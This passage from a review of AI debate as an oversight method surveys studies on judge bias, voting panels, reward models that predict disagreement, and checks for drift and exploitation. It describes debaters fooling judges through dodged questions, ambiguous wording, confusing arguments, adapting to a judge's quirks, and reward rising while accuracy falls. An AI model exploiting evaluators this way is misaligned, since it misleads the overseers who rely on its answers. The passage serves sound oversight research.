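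The study's 507 human decisions come from five experiments. The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched from right to wrong. The p-value was 0.028 after correction for the number of tests, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

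In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction. The combined gain across all three groups is about 10 points, which is still clear but smaller than the headline figure of 16 points. The headline group improved the most partly because it started lowest.

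Among the 92 people, the debate reduced the effect of the starting belief but did not remove it:

| Starting belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

The gap between the groups fell from about 1.9 to 1.1 in log-odds. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 50 people, but people who started with the false belief still chose the wrong answer more often than the right one. The debaters did not know what the judge believed, and the researchers had not trained them to win. A trained debater that could identify the belief might exploit it better, and its opponent might become better at challenging it.

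A lone adviser did not improve accuracy among 80 people, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The change in accuracy was about 19 points better with debate, with a margin of error of about 17, so debate likely has an advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

Majority voting did not remove a false belief that judges shared. When Carro and colleagues put judges of the same debate into groups of three, the majority verdict was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. But in groups where most members had started with the false belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

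Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. They showed 89 people a debate on one claim and then asked about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% on the second claim after it. The reported p-value is 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

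It remains unproven that the benefit transfers to a new question. The p-value of 1.0 doesn't rule transfer out, since it was corrected for many tests, but even the uncorrected value of about 0.14 is weak evidence for it. The paper also argues that accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the final question matched the debate. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with the benefit disappearing entirely on the new question.

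Debates helped some model judges and hurt others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when prompted to hold a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when prompted to hold a true one, which resembles the amplification of bias that Irving and Askell feared. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% when prompted with false beliefs. The prompted judges had been told both to answer from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so their results partly measure how they handled conflicting instructions.

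### People who trust the AI system

A belief about the AI system itself can also bias a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 questions each about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

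After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, about the same as the 75% they would have scored by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

No opponent argued against GPT-4 in this experiment, so it measures a bias that an opponent would have to overcome. A preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues came closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older model, and half of them also saw a short argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the model alone. The 4-point difference between the groups is within the margin of error, and the researchers did not test debates with several turns.

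A judge's trust in an AI system helps one debater over the other only when the judge knows which answer the system would choose. Khan and colleagues removed this advantage by randomly assigning the answers to two copies of a model, so the judge couldn't tell which one the model would have chosen. In a format with a solver and a critic, the solver's answer is obviously the model's choice, so a human judge who trusts the model might discount the critic.

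### Who judged, and on what questions

None of these studies trained a debater on human verdicts:

| Study | Judges | How the AI systems learned or prepared to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, tests of persuasiveness | Models | Selection and revision of drafts |
| Khan and colleagues, main human test | People | Selection of drafts |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Model | Training through self-play |
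| Kenton and colleagues | Model | Training on the judge's votes |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Prompts only |
| Recchia and colleagues | People | Prompts only |

The human studies show how people respond to debaters that have never learned from those people's verdicts, while in the training studies debaters learn from model judges, which stayed fixed throughout DeepMind's experiments. A human panel would add disagreement and drift, which neither group of studies includes.

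All of these studies also used questions with known answers, which researchers need to measure success. Such questions can make debate look safer than it would be on contested ones, partly because the side with the true answer often has a large merit lead, which can hide a quirk. In the simple model, when the better side has a merit lead of 3, an uncancelled style effect of 0.5 against it lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 92%. When the two cases are equally good, the same effect raises the chance of the side with the favoured style from 50% to 62%. A quirk that barely affects accuracy on clear questions could therefore decide many close ones.

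Contested questions also make quirks harder to expose. A judge who learns that a quote is false will usually disregard it. But in the debate about the manager, a judge who prefers sympathy to information may keep that preference after hearing the objection. If both debaters then offer sympathy to win the judge's favour, the designers get less of the useful information they wanted.

Without an answer key, the designers might not notice if an opposing debater failed to correct for the judge's quirks. In the mathematics experiment without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the researchers could detect the fall only because they had the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues expect model judges to be worse at telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Carro and colleagues left politically polarised topics out of their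 study because a change in someone's belief would not show that their judgement had improved.

Researchers can still test debate on some contested questions if they know part of what a good verdict requires. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American. Otherwise identical résumés got different response rates depending on the name. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so researchers could add a debate and measure whether the name's effect shrinks or grows. Similarly, they could swap the two sides' tones in the manager debate, keep each side's advice the same, and count how many verdicts change.

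## Ways of holding judges to one standard

An opposing debater can change what a judge hears, but the judge still decides by their own standard. Designers can also work on the judges themselves, the question they answer, or how a reward model uses their verdicts. Each approach suits some problems better than others. Extra votes, for example, reduce random errors but don't reconcile judges who want different things.

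### Taking several votes

Khan and colleagues tested panels after the fact, by combining verdicts from their main human test. Four to eight judges had answered each question in each format, and the researchers compared four rules for turning these verdicts into one answer:

- The *strict majority* is the answer that most judges chose.
- The *most confident* rule follows whichever judge was surest.
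- The *confidence-weighted majority* adds up the confidence that judges placed in each answer and takes the larger total.
- A *squared* version squares the confidences first, which gives very sure judges more weight.

Suppose two judges favour Alice with 55% confidence and a third favours Bob with 95%. Alice wins the strict majority, but Bob has the higher total confidence, 1.85 to 1.15.

All four rules improved accuracy. Confidence weighting worked best, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If judges are each right 88% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right 96% of the time and a majority of five nearly 99%, so the panels did about as well as a few independent judges would. With 47 questions, each worth about 2 percentage points, a finer comparison isn't possible.

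Khan and colleagues leave open whether the panels mainly corrected judges' errors or debaters' errors. Each judge had read a different transcript, so a panel of six combined six debates as well as six judges. If the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotes in one debate, it had five more chances to choose better ones. Poor quotes contributed to far more wrong verdicts than inattentive judges did, so a panel reading a single transcript would probably gain less. The single-transcript panel is the relevant case for training, because the reward is for one particular debate.

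A test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge supports the suspicion that a judge repeats its errors when it votes again on the same debate. Having the model vote several times on each debate raised its accuracy by 4 points, which removed 19% of its errors. These figures imply a rise from about 79% to 83%, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges, each 79% accurate, would reach 89%. More than three votes brought no further gain, so most of the errors must have recurred from vote to vote.

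Panels also use up judges' time. If judges err at random 20% of the time, detecting a given difference between two styles takes about 2.8 times as many debates with one verdict each as it would with perfect verdicts. A majority of three errs about 10% of the time and reduces the multiple to 1.6, but with three verdicts per debate, that is 4.8 times as many verdicts. If judges' time is the main constraint, it is better to collect one verdict each on more debates. Panels make more sense when debates are hard to produce or when a single verdict has to be right.

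Discarding hesitant verdicts takes less work. In debates where judges asked no questions, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of them and raised accuracy to 94%. But this removes many of the close cases, where a debater may have the most to learn. Relying on confidence also gives the debater a new way to exploit the judges. The lone advisers in Carro and colleagues' study made people more confident without making them more accurate, and a debater that learned to do the same would gain influence over a panel whose votes are weighted by confidence.

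### Choosing whom to keep

Designers can instead remove unreliable judges. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent labellers from the PluriHarms harm ratings, the majority's classification changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

Filtering out inconsistent labellers can change a panel's verdicts, and so the standard it sets, even if no labeller changes their mind. Suppose six of ten labellers call a prompt harmless and four call it harmful. If the filter removes three who said "harmless", the verdict becomes "harmful" by four to three. In PluriHarms, the less consistent labellers were also more lenient, so removing them made the panel stricter.

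Filtering may have shifted average ratings less than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They give a shift of more than 13 points out of 100, but that figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the panel. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

The paper also leaves open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Designers could judge a sample of cases themselves and check whether the panel agrees with them more often after filtering than before. This would at least show whether the filter moves the panel towards the standard they intend.

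There is also no easy way to screen people in advance. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the variation in consistency, and people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Designers have to give judges repeated cases to find out who is consistent, and a judge who misreads the instruction the same way each time will still pass.

### Narrowing what the judge decides

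Judges sometimes disagree because a whole debate gives them too much to weigh. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI staged debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the right answer against a dishonest one who defended a worse answer. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

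Free-form debates didn't reliably produce correct verdicts, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, called them unclear, or replied with new ones. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections still needed an answer.

The researchers moved to the format Christiano described, in which the judge rules only on a smaller disputed claim. The debaters simultaneously state their answers and supporting claims. Each then objects to the other's claims, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. This removes one source of disagreement between judges, who no longer have to decide whether a strong case with a small error beats a weak case that exposes it.

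Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. Suppose one claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that three are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If challenged, it lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first range and 5 and 7 for the second. Each count is correct on some reading of "between", but the total includes 5 twice.

The researchers' answer was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know which claim will come under attack. Here the question would be which end points "between" includes:

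| Copy's answer | Flaw in the argument |
|---|---|
| Only the upper one | The second range contains only 7 |
| Only the lower one | The first range contains only 2 and 3 |
| Both | The total counts 5 twice |

If copies of a debater give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction to the judge. AI debaters are easy to copy, but the researchers were working with human debaters and had to rely on them to go back and replay the debate in good faith.

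The evidence that cross-examination helps is mostly the researchers' own impression, along with theoretical results about ideal debaters. They also found that it doesn't stop a dishonest debater from making an argument so long or confusing that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the flaw. Judges were supposed to accept whatever the opponent couldn't refute, so the dishonest debater would win.

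Structured rules also help less when judges disagree about values. The debate about the manager could narrow to the claim that sympathy matters more than information, but the judges would then disagree about that claim.

### Predicting the spread of verdicts

Designers can also accept that judges disagree and train a reward model to represent it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. Instead of one score per response, the reward model predicts the range of scores that different judges, or one judge on different days, might give. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and sets

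P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts how likely each of several fixed scores is.

Suppose response a has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while b has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Response a should win about 74% of comparisons. Designers can instead rank responses cautiously, by the score that 99% of judgements would exceed. That score is about −1.5 for a and 0.3 for b, so b ranks higher.

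Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the data that pooled labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness:

| Reward model trained on pooled labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
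| Fixed scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting the spread didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when ranked by average. The improvement came from cautious ranking, which marks down anything that some judges would strongly reject. That suits harmful requests, but it would also mark down a correct argument that a minority of judges dislike. In the three-type example, a cautious designer would still choose heavy quotation over careful argument, because the lowest win rate with any type of judge is 60% for heavy quotation, 50% for careful argument and 40% for confident argument.

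The method is more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explain, and attribute the rest to hidden context. In the version with an average and a spread, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the two together. In the version with fixed scores, it fell similarly, from 0.63 for helpfulness and 0.53 for harmlessness to 0.41 for the two together. Because a value of 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other, designers should compare values only within one version. They also can't tell from a low value whether the cause is disagreement, inconsistency or drift.

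Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the predicted spread has no fixed scale. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. This doesn't affect cautious ranking or the share of explained variation, but it would undermine a rule such as "send every response with a spread above 1 to a second panel".

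Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also asking whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2, and a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time. The bars must then be one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1. They report improvements on four datasets in which labellers disagreed. But preference datasets rarely record whether a response clears each bar, so they took these labels from other reward models and model judges, which brings in those models' standards.

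A model judge can also learn to predict how a panel would split. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded model judges with 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers response B, and y is 1 if the labeller did and 0 if not. If 70% of labellers prefer B, predicting 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79 and predicting 1 gets 0.70, so the judge does best by predicting the true split. With the same total of 50,000 labels, this method on 50,000 pairs with one label each did better than ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each.

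After training, a model with 9 billion parameters agreed with the majority on 87% of test pairs, compared with at most 81% before. However, the labels came from another model playing various personas, so this is weak evidence about human disagreement. Agreement was 73% on a separate dataset with human labels.

Knowing the split doesn't change what a debater learns if its reward is the predicted share of votes, because that reward equals, on average, what it would get from a randomly chosen judge. The debater in the three-type example would still learn to quote heavily, but from a less noisy reward.

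### Giving the reward model the judge's identity

A reward model can separate standards more directly if its input includes information about who gave each verdict. Fang and colleagues cite several models that use labellers' characteristics, group memberships or other personal information. In the three-type example, such a model could learn separate win rates for each type of judge instead of one average.

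Designers could then choose whose standard to apply. If type X judges come closest to the intended standard, the reward model can score every debate as a type X judge would, and the debater would learn to argue carefully, as those judges prefer. Similarly, when standards drift, a reward model given the date of each judgement can apply the latest standard instead of the average.

A debater that knows who is judging could switch to the style that type of judge prefers. Designers therefore need to give the reward model this information but withhold it from the debater. They should also apply the same standard to every debate. If the reward model scores medical debates as medical specialists would and legal debates as lawyers would, the debater can infer from the topic whose preferences to appeal to.

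Debaters can also use a reward model that imitates individual judges for practice. A debater might need dozens of debates with a real type Y judge to discover that the judge favors confidence, but could run thousands with a simulated one. Designers who build such a model therefore have to control who can use it.

Learning each judge's standard also requires many verdicts from that judge. Grouping similar judges reduces the number needed, but hides differences within the group. Ghafouri and colleagues add that even with more detailed models of labellers, it is still necessary to ask whether a response expresses a preference at all. A model that assumes everyone has a standard may infer one from the random answers of a person with no opinion.

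### Replacing people with a model judge

Using one model to judge every debate seems to remove disagreement between judges, though its verdicts can still contradict each other. The model is cheaper than a panel of people, doesn't get tired, and can't drift as long as nobody changes it or its instructions.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one. It averaged 13.6% overall, but 2.9% on 14 of the tasks and 23.6% on the other 15.

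Two runs of the same judge disagree at a higher rate than the flip rate. If 20% of a judge's verdicts on a task differ from the majority, two runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). But Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and a judge's verdicts should flip less often when one response is clearly better.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only the run and the order of the responses | 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority |
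| Randomness in the model's output turned down to zero | The flip rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other |
| The wording of the instruction | The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests |
| The judge | The two models' majority verdicts differed on 7 of 29 tasks |

Because the order of the responses varied between runs, some flips may reflect a preference for the response shown first or second rather than random error. Keeping the order fixed would reduce the flips, but the preference would remain and a debater could exploit it.

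Repeated votes made the verdicts more stable. A single vote matched the majority of all 50 votes about 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 votes matched it 95% of the time. But this only measures agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong, and more votes would not remove a consistent preference. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured response A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever response came first, but concedes that it may partly be a preference for the model's own work, since GPT-4o-mini had written all the A responses.

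The study used only two small models from one company, both since overtaken by newer ones, so current judges may have different flip rates. But whatever the flip rate, when one model judges every debate, its quirks are shared across all of them. If designers replace the three-type panel with a model that judges like type Y, confident argument wins 80% of debates instead of 59%. In DeepMind's experiment without a critic, the solver likewise had only one judge to learn to fool.

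A model judge's confidence may not reveal its quirks either. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could reverse its verdict when the order of the two answers was switched and still be more than 98% confident.

Examples can bring a model judge closer to the intended standard. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few past debates with the correct answers raised its accuracy by about 6 points. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct answers to 569 debates between people also helped, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. These methods depend on knowing the correct answers, so they don't settle what a judge should value in a debate about advice.

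### Checking for drift and exploitation

Designers can check for drift by mixing the same recorded debates, called anchor cases, into judges' ordinary work at regular intervals. Because the debates are the same each time, a change in the verdicts can't be due to better debaters. The method adapts the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for checking individual labellers.

Judges may remember a debate, so each judge should see an anchor case only once. Designers can give the same cases to different, randomly chosen panel members each month, which tracks the panel as a whole rather than any one judge. If the panel's agreement with the designers' own verdicts falls from 90% to 80%, about 100 anchor verdicts a month would typically be enough to detect the change. Those verdicts should come from many judges, because two strict judges could otherwise be mistaken for a change in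 the whole panel.

If one side of an anchor case is obviously better, judges may keep agreeing on it while their standards move apart. Differences show up more clearly in debates where one side exposes a small error and the other gives more useful information. Designers also need to add new cases as debaters develop new tactics, since old transcripts don't show how judges respond to them.

Designers can detect exploitation by holding some judges out of training. They divide the panel at random, train the debater on one group's verdicts, and compare its win rates before the two groups against the same opponent. If it wins 65% of debates before the training judges but only 55% before the others, it has probably learned something specific to the training judges. Detecting a gap of this size takes about 180 debates with each group. Designers also have to keep the held-out verdicts out of every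 training decision, because choosing the version of the debater that the held-out judges favor is a way of training on their verdicts.

Khan and colleagues ran a version of this check with the two model judges that had not picked the debaters' drafts. The results are reassuring about accuracy, but they don't rule out tactics that work on all the judges.

A quirk shared by a group of judges can also escape this test. If both halves of the panel contain type Y judges, a debater that has learned to recognise them will exploit the quirk in both halves. Designers can look for this by giving the debater the same debate twice, changing only the judge's questions so that they sound like type X in one version and type Y in the other. If the debater gives careful evidence in one version and little more than confident assertions in the other, it is adapting to the judge, even if its win rate is the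 same in both halves of the panel.

Held-out judges can't reveal a quirk that nearly everyone shares. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, misled people who had taken no part in the training. To find such quirks, designers need some verdicts from people with more time or information than ordinary judges, such as people who can read the whole story. If ordinary judges increasingly vote for the debater but these better-placed judges find its answers no more accurate, the debater has become more persuasive without becoming more truthful.
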